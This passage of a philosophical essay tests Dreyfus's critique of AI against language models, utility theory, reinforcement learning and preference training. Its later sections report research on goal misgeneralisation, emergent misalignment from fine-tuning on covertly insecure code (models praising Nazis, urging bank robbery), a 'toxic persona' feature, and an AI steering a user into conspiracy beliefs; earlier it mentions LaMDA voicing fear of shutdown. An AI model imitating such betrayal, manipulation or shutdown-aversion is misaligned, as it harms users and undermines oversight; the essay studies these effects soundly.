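Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, find an early example of this third way in Deep Blue. Dreyfus had considered three methods by which a computer might play chess: search every line of play, use a mathematical shortcut, or follow rules of thumb that experts had put into words. Deep Blue also used a store of 700,000 games by grandmasters. When a position appeared in that store, the program looked up which moves players had made there, how often, how strong the players were and how the games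 ended. It then gave a bonus to moves with a good record, and sometimes played one without any search. The stored games gave the program a usable record of the grandmasters' skill, even though the grandmasters could not have stated that skill as rules.

Martin and Williams somewhat overstate this for chess. Deep Blue still relied heavily on search, and AlphaZero later needed no human games. But AlphaZero could learn from its own games because the rules of chess define winning. No rules define a tactful letter or a good birthday present, so a machine that has to write or choose one depends much more on the records people have left.

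Martin and Williams describe ChatGPT as the machine part of an "extended-mind cyborg", in which people contribute the training text and the prompts. When a model works for a day on one instruction, people contribute less through prompts but as much as before through the training text. They also found ChatGPT poor at deductive logic, but newer models have overcome this weakness.

Durt and colleagues explain why a record of what people have written would be enough by drawing on Wittgenstein, who held that the meaning of a word is largely its use. If that is right, a model that captures the patterns of written use also captures part of the meaning. They compare language to a glove that the hands of its speakers have shaped, and that a language model moves with no hand inside it.

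They gave GPT-3 a question from a survey on the Covid pandemic, asking whether the respondent had had any strange or unfamiliar experiences. It replied that it had been feeling more anxious and having intrusive thoughts about the virus. This was a typical human answer, although GPT-3 had not lived through the pandemic. They explain in the same way why Google's model LaMDA told an engineer in 2022 that it had a deep fear of being shut down. The model had repeated a science fiction cliché about computers that fear being switched off.

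This explanation works well for models' talk about feelings, but less well for their help with long-open mathematical problems. Durt and colleagues allow that old patterns can combine into something new. But if combining patterns can help solve such problems, it may also be a large part of what mathematicians do. In that case, the fact that models combine patterns does not show that they lack understanding.

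Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, defended that conclusion in 2022, writing that "statistics do amount to understanding" in any falsifiable sense. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, however, argued in 2020 that a system that learns only from the form of language cannot learn meaning, because meaning connects words with something outside language.

An experiment with the board game Othello counts against the strongest version of their view. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on written lists of moves, without showing it a board. They could then tell from the network's internal activity which pieces were on which squares. When they changed that activity to match a different position, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. The model had learned something about the board that the moves describe. But an Othello board is as small and tidy as SHRDLU's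 world of blocks, so the result does not show how much a model can learn about ordinary life in this way.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, draw on Heidegger to give a version of Bender and Koller's view. They argue that words in a transformer relate only to other words, without the sense of time, mood and care that stops people from believing absurdities. Asked how Galileo's lessons influenced Aristotle, a model may fluently describe the influence, although Aristotle lived nearly two thousand years earlier. They admit that newer models are less likely to make this mistake, but say that added safeguards only hide the flaw. A theory is hard to test if failures confirm it and successes do not count against it. They also claim that a transformer has no way to decline to answer. It does have to produce words, but those words can be "I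 don't know", and developers can train it to say so when it doesn't know.

### When nothing matters to the model

Dreyfus argued that a machine cannot find what is relevant in ordinary human situations if nothing matters to it. He also argued that nothing does matter to a machine, because it lacks the bodily needs and the upbringing through which things come to matter to people. Language models find what is relevant well enough to show that one of these claims is false. Either something matters to them, or a machine can find what is relevant to people without anything mattering to it.

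Shakeri chooses the second possibility, that attention calculates relevance without caring about it. The argument rests partly on softmax, which puts everything on one scale. In the example of Mary, "window" can gain weight only if "dog" loses it. Shakeri compares this to the way public opinion, in Heidegger's account, makes everything comparable, and presents the comparison as an interpretation, not a literal claim about networks. It still proves little, because the weights determine how much one word informs another, and a model can use them to write a good defence of the view that some values cannot be compared.

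More importantly, Shakeri argues that a system without care cannot question its own objective. A program that a hospital uses to cut costs might do so by denying treatment to expensive patients, and nothing in the program would register a problem. A manager carrying out the same policy might at least feel that something was wrong. Shakeri admits that people often carry out such policies anyway, and claims only that they are capable of this unease.

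The argument fits a program that only minimises a number. But a language model with the same job could generate the objection that the policy is cruel, since people have written a great deal about cruelty in hospitals. Shakeri could answer that the objection would belong to those people and not to the model. The model's performance doesn't refute this, because a system can describe a concern accurately without having it. Whether the model has the concern would matter in practice if it dropped the objection as soon as its instructions or further training favoured the policy. But people who care also give in to pressure, so this would not prove that the model had never cared.

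Shakeri suggests that we treat machines as equipment, like Heidegger's hammer, instead of trying to make them care about human values. The user would supply the purpose and take responsibility for the result. This is sensible for a program that answers one question at a time, but a model that works alone for a day makes hundreds of choices that its user never sees. Unlike a hammer, it has to recognise which of those choices the user would mind.

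## Whether human concerns can be written as a table of values

The obvious way to tell a machine what its user would mind is to give it a list of what the user values, with a number for how much each item counts. Economists call such an assignment of numbers a *utility function*. Dreyfus considered this approach in his 1972 chapter on human needs because it also seemed to offer a way to solve the relevance problem. If people organise facts by their goals, a programmer could store a list of goals and priorities along with the facts, and the program could use the list to find the facts it needs.

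Dreyfus traced the wish for an explicit standard back to Socrates. In one of Plato's dialogues, Euthyphro is about to turn in his father for murder in the name of piety. Socrates asks him what makes all pious actions pious, so that Socrates can use the answer to judge other actions. Dreyfus thought Socrates was already asking for a program, and that what matters to people cannot be written as one.

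### Watanabe on values and objectives

Satosi Watanabe, a pattern-recognition researcher, suggested in 1965 that "a man has values while a machine has objectives". People have objectives too, but they derive them from values that are unspecific and partly emotional. A robot judges by a table or a definite criterion. Once someone has fixed the utility and probability of each outcome, the robot can pursue the best one as well as a person can, but Watanabe thought it could never reach the source of the utilities.

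He also argued that judging similarity depends on values. If every logical combination of basic properties counts as a property, any two different objects have the same number of properties in common. Suppose the only basic properties are being red and being round, and compare a red ball with a red box and with a blue box. The red ball and the red box share four properties: "red", "red or round", "red or not round" and "red or not red". The red ball and the blue box also share four: "both red and round, or neither", "red or not round", "round or not red" and "red or not red". The first pair seems more alike only because people care more about "red" than about "both or neither".

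Dreyfus liked this conclusion but thought Watanabe had not explained why a machine couldn't have values. If values are just vaguer than objectives, a programmer can store a range of numbers instead of a single number. Dreyfus thought Watanabe's mistake was to talk about values at all, because the word makes what matters to people sound like another property of things, such as hardness or colour.

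### Heidegger's objection

This complaint comes from Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927), which argues that adding a value to a physical description of a hammer adds nothing to our understanding of what it is to be a hammer. Philosophers may try this if they start from Descartes's view that physical things are basically matter extended in space, because they then have to explain what makes a hammer more than a lump of wood and metal. Heidegger answers that they are still treating the hammer as present-at-hand, an object to contemplate, and giving it one more characteristic. He also denies that usefulness is a "subjective colouring" that people put on neutral stuff. A hammer's weight counts for or against it only when there is something to hammer, so people must understand the hammer as a tool before they can judge which of its properties are good.

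Heidegger's account of how people understand tools is plausible, but it does not refute every philosophy of value. His contemporary Max Scheler held that people feel values directly in practical life, without first meeting neutral things and then adding values to them.

Decision theorists also have an answer, because they attach utilities to whole outcomes rather than to things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who is going out with friends and can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racquet. The value of each depends on where the friends go. In the theory of the statistician Leonard Savage, utilities therefore belong to outcomes such as "I bring a bathing suit to the beach".

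But somebody still has to decide how much of the situation to include in each outcome. The bathing suit is worth less if the water is freezing, or if the friends plan to spend the day in a café. Each such detail doubles the number of outcomes in the table. The table was supposed to help a program find the relevant facts, but whoever writes the table has to find those facts first.

### Consulting a table and noticing a gate

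A concern is something an agent cares about that shapes what the agent notices. One difference Dreyfus describes between a concern and a table of values is that a table must be specific, while a concern becomes only as specific as the situation demands. A father who wants his daughter to be safe can wait until there is a storm to decide how long a delay he would accept to avoid driving her through it.

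The other difference is that a machine has to check its table at set intervals to measure its progress and choose its next step, whereas a concern influences a person all the time. At a garden party, the same father notices an open gate beside a pond while he is talking about something else. A program with "daughter's safety: 100" in its table would have to wait until it next checked the table, and then work out that the gate matters. Dreyfus made a similar criticism of Simon and the psychologist Walter Reitman, who had tried to simulate emotions by letting them interrupt a program's work on a problem. He thought emotions guide people's thinking throughout.

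This was a fair description of programs in 1972, but it doesn't fit a trained neural network. When AlphaZero's network receives a new chess position, it rates some moves above others before any search. Training has built the goal of winning into how the network responds to every position. AlphaZero may not care about winning, but that goal guides its play without a table of values that it consults at intervals.

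Dreyfus also claimed that when people turn their deepest concerns into objects to study and choose between, those concerns lose their grip. He thought this process had ended in the view, which he found in Nietzsche and Sartre, that people choose their values arbitrarily and can drop them just as arbitrarily. He is probably right in some cases, since a woman who ranks her friends by importance may already have grown less attached to them. But people also write vows to strengthen a commitment. And even if listing a person's concerns did weaken them, a machine could still use the list as a record of what they had been.

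### What a utility function describes

Decision theory does not require an agent with a utility function to look values up in a table, though Dreyfus writes as if it does. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the chance of rain is 60 per cent. Staying dry with an umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet has 0, and staying dry without an umbrella has 10. The *expected utility* of a choice is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so this person should take it.

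In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed where such numbers could come from. Their theorem concerns *lotteries*, which are options with known chances of different results. It applies to anyone whose preferences meet four conditions:

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
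- *Continuity*: if B comes between A and C in the person's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: mixing A and B in the same proportion with a third lottery does not change which of the two the person prefers.

The theorem shows that the results can then be assigned numbers so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. We can find these numbers by giving the worst result 0 and the best 10, then offering the person a choice between the middle result for certain and a gamble between the other two. Someone who finds these equally good when the gamble has a one-in-two chance of the best result gives the middle result a utility of 5. Someone who hates carrying umbrellas might find them equally good when that chance is one in three, which gives a utility of about 3.3. With a 40 per cent chance of dry weather, the first person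 takes the umbrella and the second leaves it, although they rank the three results in the same order. The scale is arbitrary, since doubling every number and adding 3 changes nobody's choice.

The numbers summarise preferences, and the theorem doesn't require them to be in anyone's head. The encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* explains that rational agents merely act as if they maximise expected utility. The father at the party could therefore have a utility function in this sense, even if concern alone makes him notice the gate. His concerns may produce the choices that the utility function describes.

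The theorem is less helpful to someone who wants to write the table, because it derives the numbers from a person's preferences, while a programmer needs the numbers first or must infer them from a sample of choices. It also applies only to preferences that meet the conditions, and people's often don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of comparing the good in an ascetic monk's life with the good in a happy libertine's. A utility function must rank one life higher or rate them equal, but a person may do neither. Such a person isn't indifferent, because someone who rated the lives equally would prefer the monk's if his cell were slightly warmer.

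Experiments give Dreyfus some support. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets worth about the same on average, one with a high chance of a small prize and the other with a low chance of a larger one. Many people chose the safer bet but asked for more money to sell the riskier one. No single ranking of the two bets fits both answers. People sometimes seem to form a preference only when asked, and how they are asked affects which preference they form.

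### Todes and the man who falls in love

Dreyfus argues that a need can exist before there is anything definite for a table to record. He took the idea from Samuel Todes, the American philosopher who wrote *Body and World*. On this account, people who have a need at first feel only restlessness or discomfort, and they try things until something relieves it. They have no description of what they need to compare each thing with. Once they are satisfied, it seems to them that they had needed exactly this all along. Todes called the first satisfaction of a need a *creative discovery*.

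In Dreyfus's example, a man falls in love with a particular woman. He did not need her in particular before, but now he does, and he cannot help seeing his earlier life as one that lacked her. Dreyfus says the man has become the sort of person who needs this relationship, rather than simply discovering the need in himself or arbitrarily choosing it.

Changes like this affect everything else a person cares about, and Dreyfus thought whole communities go through them. He drew on Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who argued that a scientific revolution changes what scientists count as a fact. In Dreyfus's account, Christianity made a new kind of love possible and made heroism suspect as a sign of pride. He concluded that human beings have no fixed nature, so a programmer would have no final list of needs to copy.

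The whole argument has six steps:

1. People's needs determine which facts are relevant to them.
2. Some needs are indefinite. Until something satisfies such a need, there is no fact about exactly what it is a need for.
3. Satisfaction makes the need definite and so changes which facts are relevant.
4. A table of values must specify beforehand what will satisfy a need and how much that counts.
5. A digital machine cannot do without such a table by having indefinite needs itself, because it is always in one definite state or another.
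6. A digital machine therefore cannot simulate indefinite human needs, or the gratification that makes them definite.

The last step is the claim that Dreyfus made in 1972 about a machine "whose only mode of existence is a series of determinate states". The psychologist Stuart Sutherland disputed the first step at the time, calling hunger, thirst and similar drives "parochial" because he could imagine an intelligent system without them. He seems to have been right about machines, since language models find much of what is relevant to people without feeling hunger or thirst. But the first step could still be true of people, and a machine that serves them would then have to keep up with their changing needs.

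### Unknown needs and indefinite ones

One objection to the second step is that a need may be definite before anyone knows what it is. Sailors with scurvy needed vitamin C for centuries before chemists identified it. They could learn very little from their discomfort, and what would cure them did not depend on what they tried first. Bodily needs are often like this, which is awkward for Dreyfus because he thought bodily needs ultimately give people their sense of what is relevant.

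Love is a better case for Dreyfus. A man who falls in love could probably have been happy with many different women, so before he met this one, no fact made her the one he needed. An opponent can reply that he already had a definite need for somebody within a certain range, and that meeting her narrowed it. The man cannot settle the matter from memory, because on Todes's account any satisfied need looks in hindsight as if it had always been definite.

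Even if satisfying a need makes it more specific, a machine's needs could change in the same way. A newly hatched gosling follows the first suitable moving thing it sees, usually its mother, and then keeps following it. Before hatching, it had no need for that particular goose. A few lines of code could make a robot store the first face its camera detects and look for that face from then on.

Dreyfus could answer that love changes the lover's standards, while the gosling's standards for what to follow stay the same. A man who never cared about opera or children may come to care about both. But a neural network's standards can change too, because further training adjusts the connections it uses to evaluate later cases. They may not change in the way people's do, but that would be because of how the network learns, and the second and third steps do not rule out a machine that learns in a more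 human way.

### Indefinite needs in a definite machine

The fifth step is mistaken because a state can be definite even when what it represents is not. The sentence "I want something, but I don't know what" is made up of definite letters, and a weather program can store a 60 per cent chance of rain as an exact number.

A program can represent incomplete preferences by storing several utility functions and ranking one option above another only if all of them do. Suppose one function gives the monk's life 8 and the libertine's 5, while another gives them 4 and 7. The program ranks neither life above the other. If a warmer cell adds 1 to the monk's score in both functions, the scores become 9 to 5 and 5 to 7, so the program still ranks neither higher, just like the undecided person. Economists have studied incomplete preferences since the 1960s. A program can also represent uncertainty about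 what someone wants, for example by giving the first function a probability of 70 per cent and the second 30, and adjusting these figures as it observes the person's reactions.

The fifth step applies to people's brains too. Dreyfus thought the brain was probably analogue, but a continuously varying voltage also has a definite value at each moment. If definite states ruled out indefinite needs, people could not have such needs either. If a digital computer can in principle simulate a brain, as Dreyfus conceded, the simulation would also behave as though it had indefinite needs.

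Dreyfus's followers can still object to storing several utility functions with probabilities. The method assumes that one of the stored functions is right and is meant to identify it. If the man's need became definite only when he fell in love, no function that specified this woman was right beforehand. Before Christianity, probably nobody would have thought to include a function that ranked a saint's sacrifice above a hero's victory. A learning machine could form a new function after such a change, but its designers could not have tested beforehand whether that function was right.

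### Vampires and music lessons

The philosopher L. A. Paul has examined a similar difficulty for people who try to make decisions by expected utility. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul imagines someone with a single chance to become a vampire who drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. The person's friends and relatives have all become vampires and recommend it enthusiastically, but nobody can know what being a vampire is like without becoming one.

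Paul calls an experience *transformative* if it teaches people something they could not have learned without it and changes what they care about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives falling in love for the first time as an example. A review of Paul's book *Transformative Experience* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that people who do not know what the experience is like cannot know how it will change their preferences. Paul's preferred answer is that they should ask whether they value finding out, regardless of how good or bad the experience turns out to be.

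Her argument requires less than Dreyfus's. It requires only that someone cannot know how much they would enjoy being a vampire, even if there is already a fact about it, so it does not show that any need is indefinite. Critics reply that people can estimate this reasonably well from others' accounts and similar experiences of their own. A machine that had read what millions of parents wrote about having children might estimate better than any individual could. It would still have to decide whether to advise a childless woman based on her present preferences or those she would have as a mother, and more accounts from parents would not settle that.

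The philosopher Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that people seldom acquire new values all at once. One of her examples is a student who takes a music class because she hopes to come to appreciate classical music. The student can tell that the music is worth appreciating, but also that she does not yet grasp its value well. Callard calls such reasons *proleptic* because they rest on a value that the student expects to understand better later. The student works towards this value over months, whereas Dreyfus's lover finds that his values have already changed. She can also misjudge what is good in the music, so she is learning about its value as well as changing herself.

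A music service that relied only on this student's listening behavior would recommend more of what she already enjoyed, because she skips the symphonies. She could correct it by typing "I want to learn to love this", and the service could then recommend easier symphonies first. So people can put an aspiration into words, and a machine could act on it. Her sentence indicates what she wants to move toward, but a table of values would also need a number now for how much the music will be worth to her, which she cannot yet judge.

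### The version that survives

Dreyfus gave a good reason not to treat any table of values as final. A table can record what matters to people at one time, given the options they know about, and become wrong later even if it was correct when written. Callard's example of the student is enough to show this, even if most needs turn out to be definite and merely unknown. However, Dreyfus did not show that a digital machine cannot represent or simulate indefinite needs. He was also wrong to treat a concern and a utility function as alternatives, since a utility function can describe the choices that a concern produces.

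A designer could accept this and have the machine revise its table whenever people react to something new. This works well if satisfaction reveals a need that was already there. But if satisfaction helps create the need, as Todes thought, the machine can also make its table accurate by changing the person. Dreyfus had a related worry in 1972, that human nature was so malleable that people who took the computer as their model might become more like machines.

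Suppose a lonely man starts talking to a chatbot every evening, and after a few months he cannot imagine giving it up. He says it is what he needed all along. On Todes's account, he might have said the same about a choir or a dog if either had relieved his loneliness first. His satisfaction is real but is weak evidence that the chatbot was what he needed when he began.

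## Reward set by a designer and values inferred from people

If designers reward a chatbot for satisfying its users, it counts as a success when a lonely man comes to need it. In his 1992 introduction, Dreyfus asked who decides on such rewards. He and his brother were discussing reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour to obtain more of a numerical reward. Dreyfus called it a small step in the right direction because the system learns from the results of its actions and doesn't need a teacher who knows the correct action.

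### The shortest way across a city

*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) lists four parts that a reinforcement learner usually has. Its *policy* determines what it does in each situation, and its *reward signal* defines its goal. A *value function* estimates how good each situation is in the long run, and a *model* predicts how the surroundings will respond.

Dreyfus's example does not use the model. A device has to learn the shortest way from point A to point B in a city, and at each crossing it knows only where it is and which directions it can take. For each crossing, it learns the best direction and the distance from there to B. Dreyfus calls this distance the "value" of the crossing, so here the word means only an estimate of the distance left to travel.

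Suppose the device is at a crossing that it estimates to be 1,000 metres from B. It turns east and after 300 metres reaches another crossing, with an estimate of 500 metres. It then learns from this step:

1. It adds the distance it has just covered to the estimate for the new crossing, which gives 300 + 500 = 800 metres.
2. It compares this with its old estimate of 1,000 metres. Going east looks 200 metres better than expected.
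3. It moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new figure. If the programmer has set it to move halfway, the estimate falls to 900 metres.
4. It becomes more likely to turn east at that crossing next time.

Over many trips, accurate estimates spread backwards from B, and the device learns to take the shortest route without a map or a plan. If the city closes a road, the distances change and the device adjusts. Dreyfus thought this matched the way people learn most skills, by trial and error. It also matched his observation that experts can quickly tell how good a situation is but usually can't explain how they know.

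### Who decides what counts as reward

Dreyfus thought such a device would still have trouble with new situations and with finding what is relevant. He then described a problem that would remain even if engineers solved both:

1. A reinforcement learner needs a rule that fixes the reward for each step.
2. In a game or a search for the shortest route, the task itself determines the rule.
3. In ordinary life, nothing does. Even if people only wanted as much satisfaction as possible, a programmer would need a rule for how satisfying each action would be in each situation.
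4. People neither have nor need such a rule, because their needs, desires and emotions directly give them a sense of whether they are acting appropriately.
5. If these depend on a vulnerable body and an upbringing in a culture, a machine that has neither must rely on a rule that nobody can write.

The second step is too large a concession to the engineers. Even in route-finding, the programmer chose to measure distance, although someone crossing a city may prefer well-lit streets or no stairs. The fourth step does not distinguish people from machines, since a trained network such as AlphaZero doesn't consult a rule for its goal either. The argument is strongest on where the standard comes from, because someone has to decide what the machine's reward will be, whereas a baby likes sugar without anyone having specified it.

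This extends Dreyfus's 1992 dilemma to values. Designers can try to state everything that matters to people, or try to build a learner that already shares enough human concerns to pick up the rest. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that most of AI still takes the first approach. Machines now learn how to act, but programmers still write the objective that drives the learning. LaCroix concludes that these systems' "values" are as brittle as symbolic AI's rules were. The obvious reply is that a machine could learn its objective too.

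### Working backwards from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning finds behaviour that earns a lot of reward under a given reward function. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000, infers a reward function that would explain someone's behaviour.

To infer what people value from their choices, a machine needs an assumption about how those choices depend on what they want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual assumption, *Boltzmann rationality*, under which the probability of a choice is proportional to *e*<sup>βU</sup>. Here U is the expected utility of the choice and β measures how reliably the person chooses what is better. If β is zero, the person chooses at random, and if it is very large, the person almost always takes the best option.

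Suppose a woman can walk to work along a road or, more slowly, through a park. If the park has a utility of 2, the road has a utility of 0, and β is 1, the two terms are *e*<sup>2</sup> ≈ 7.4 and *e*<sup>0</sup> = 1. She should then choose the park on 7.4 out of 8.4 mornings, or 88 per cent. A machine that observes her choices can work backwards to infer that she likes the park enough to make up for the longer walk.

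The same mornings also fit a utility of −2 for the park and a β of −1, because βU is still 2. On this reading she hates the park and reliably chooses what she hates. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that even preferring simpler explanations does not rule out such readings. LaCroix points out that this is essentially Wittgenstein's problem about rules, since any stretch of behaviour fits many rules. Dreyfus's argument about generalisation applies to motives in the same way.

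Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. This would exclude the woman who hates the park and let a machine treat a hurried choice as weaker evidence than a considered one. The designer has to supply this assumption, as Dreyfus would expect, but one assumption about people in general is far less than a rule for every action in every situation.

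A different objection would apply even if the inference were perfect. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that what people do never establishes what they ought to do. They discuss a robot wheelchair that learned to keep right by watching pedestrians. They suggest that it would become a "demon wheelchair" on a crowded New York street, where it would learn to jostle people.

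They want designers to give machines principles to follow instead, and offer a test for theft. Someone steals a watch from an open display because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, the shop would guard its goods and he could not get away with it, so the theft fails the test. But whoever applies the test has to describe his act as taking an item on display, because it doesn't matter that the item is a watch. A machine must therefore know which facts are relevant before it can apply the principle, which was Dreyfus's original complaint about rules.

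### A machine that asks

A machine that only watches may also infer a person's reward function correctly but mistakenly adopt it as its own. If it sees a woman make coffee every morning, it may try to get coffee for itself. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* to avoid this. They treat the situation as a game in which person and machine are both scored by the person's reward function, but only the person knows that function. This gives the person a reason to teach the machine what she values and the machine a reason to learn it.

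Suppose the machine assigns a 60 per cent probability to the woman wanting coffee and 40 per cent to her wanting tea. The right drink scores 10, the wrong one scores −10, and interrupting her with a question subtracts 1. Making coffee without asking has an expected score of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Asking first gives 10 − 1 = 9, so the machine asks. Once the probability of coffee reaches 96 per cent, the expected score for making it without asking is 9.2, so the machine stops asking.

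This machine acts sensibly while it learns what the woman values, without having been told. The method assumes that she already has a definite preference and that it stays the same while the machine learns it. These assumptions are harmless with drinks, but not with the kind of indefinite needs Todes described.

LaCroix doubts that a machine can learn enough about what people want from their behaviour alone. People delegating a task have information about their wishes that the machine lacks, and LaCroix argues that only language can convey it in as much detail as the task requires. Parents, for example, talk to their children as well as setting an example. When LaCroix wrote this in 2022, machines that could hold such a conversation were only just appearing, and their developers were already using people's judgements to train them.

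### Training on preferences

The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a *reward model*, a network that gives any answer a score, and then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers with high scores. If r<sub>A</sub> and r<sub>B</sub> are the scores of answers A and B, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

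P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>).

This is Boltzmann rationality with two options and a β of 1. If the two options score equally, A has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. That chance rises to 73 per cent if A leads by one point and 88 per cent if it leads by two.

Suppose a reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, which implies a 27 per cent chance that a person will pick B. If the person does pick B, the error is 0.73. If training moves each score by half of that, A falls to 1.63 and B rises to 1.37, which raises B's predicted chance to 43 per cent. In practice, training changes the network's connections, so the scores of similar answers change as well.

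This answers much of Dreyfus's critique. Nobody writes a rule for how satisfying each answer is, and the people making the comparisons use the quick, unexplained sense of better and worse that he attributed to experts. The machine can use their sense of what is appropriate without having needs or a body. But the reward model still has to generalize from their choices to answers they never saw, and a language model trained against it for too long can learn to produce answers that score well but that people would dislike.

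The formula also gives each answer a single score, regardless of who judges it or when. If people split evenly, the scores are equal, even if half strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B. The same happens if each person finds the answers impossible to compare, like the lives of the monk and the libertine. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that alignment methods usually treat preferences as fixed, complete, and independent of context and of other people.

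Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept inferring a reward from people's preferences for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade one good against another. They mainly object that a preference does not record the reasons behind it. People prefer an answer because it is honest or helpful, words that both describe and evaluate. A machine that knows only which answer people preferred has little basis for judging a new kind of case. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would therefore have assistants follow the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected should negotiate, and they think language models may learn much of what "honest" and "helpful" mean from text. They agree with Dreyfus that numbers leave out what makes things matter, but they think the missing part is mostly reasons and concepts, which is closer to McDowell's view.

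### When preferences change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a problem with assuming fixed preferences, using the example of a man called Bob. An AI system can leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories. He currently rates being shown them at −100, but he will rate it at +100 once he believes them. A system that adds up his ratings as they come in, much as recommender systems add up clicks, gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three steps. It would get less by leaving him alone, so it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he ends up content.

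Holding the system to Bob's original preferences would prevent this. But if he already believes the theories when the system learns his preferences, it will keep supplying them. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that learned what its user wanted while he was in an unhealthy frame of mind might encourage that frame of mind, even if he would otherwise have come to question it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either risks rewarding influence the person would not want or is so cautious that the best action is often to do nothing.

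They also notice that the same numbers can fit a happier story. If the system plays symphonies to a student who dislikes them now and will love them later, the figures could be the same as Bob's, though few people would call the result manipulation. The cases differ in what the change means in the person's life, which the rewards don't record. Dreyfus could fairly claim this as support. But it doesn't show that a machine can't tell the cases apart, since a language model that can read both stories has more information than the numbers alone provide.

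*Constructive Alignment* (2026) generalizes the criticism, arguing that interaction constructs people's preferences and does not merely reveal them. A developer who measures success by whether preferences are satisfied therefore cannot distinguish a system that respects people's choices from one that shapes what they want. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously hopeful, because people manage without a theory to help friends whose wishes change. Dreyfus would have agreed that people can do this, but not that machines could.

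### Running past the coin

A machine can learn the wrong goal even when its designer has chosen the right reward. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right end. When the researchers put it somewhere else, their agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

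Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The reward was for getting the coin, but "get the coin" and "run to the right" had earned the same reward in every training level. The agents learned the wrong goal much as the network in the tank story learned the wrong category, though the tank story may not be true. Placing the coin at random in even a few per cent of the training levels made the agents miss it much less often, so varied data helps here too.

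Unlike the CoinRun agents, which learned only from the game, a language model has learned a great deal about people before this kind of training begins, and that changes what it learns from a reward or an example.

### From insecure code to bad character

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, on 6,000 requests for programming help, paired with answers whose code had security flaws. The users had not asked for the flaws, and the answers did not mention them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trained model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice in response to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to general misconduct *emergent misalignment*.

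Betley and colleagues also trained models on two comparison sets. One answered the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had users ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither set produced general misconduct. The code was identical in the teaching set and the original one, so the difference must come from what writing it meant in each conversation. In the original set, the assistant betrayed users by putting flaws in their programs without telling them, while in the teaching set it helped users who had asked for flawed examples.

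*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect in models trained to give bad advice about health, law, money and other subjects, with 6,000 requests for each subject. When asked how to make money quickly, a model that had learned to give wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

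Wang and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model saw no examples of bad answers to copy and received only a score for each of its own. General misconduct still appeared in many runs. Some of these models described themselves in their written reasoning as having a "bad boy" persona. The researchers suggest that the reward brought out something already present in the model.

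They looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity down into separate features. Of 2.1 million features, one, which they call a "toxic persona", controlled the effect most strongly. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misbehave, and suppressing it in the badly trained models made them behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did similar work on four open models and found that strengthening a single feature could make as many as 62 per cent of answers misaligned. They then searched a million web documents for text that matched such features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

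This poses a difficulty for Dreyfus's dilemma. The models had learned from text to group betraying a user with lying and cruelty, even though a flawed program looks nothing like an insult. People group actions this way, and the models learned to do so without a body or an upbringing. Reward could then select a character that people had already described instead of building one from nothing.

### Recorder solos and fishing trips

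Other experiments show that models can group traits in strange ways. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The training also led to some general misconduct, although nobody would take such a taste as a sign of bad character.

Tan and colleagues found a way to limit the spread. They put the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of every training example and removed it after training. The models still learned to write insecure code but gave far fewer misaligned answers to other questions. They argue that the instruction makes the bad behaviour unsurprising, so training changes the model's general character less. The teaching requests in the earlier experiment probably worked the same way.

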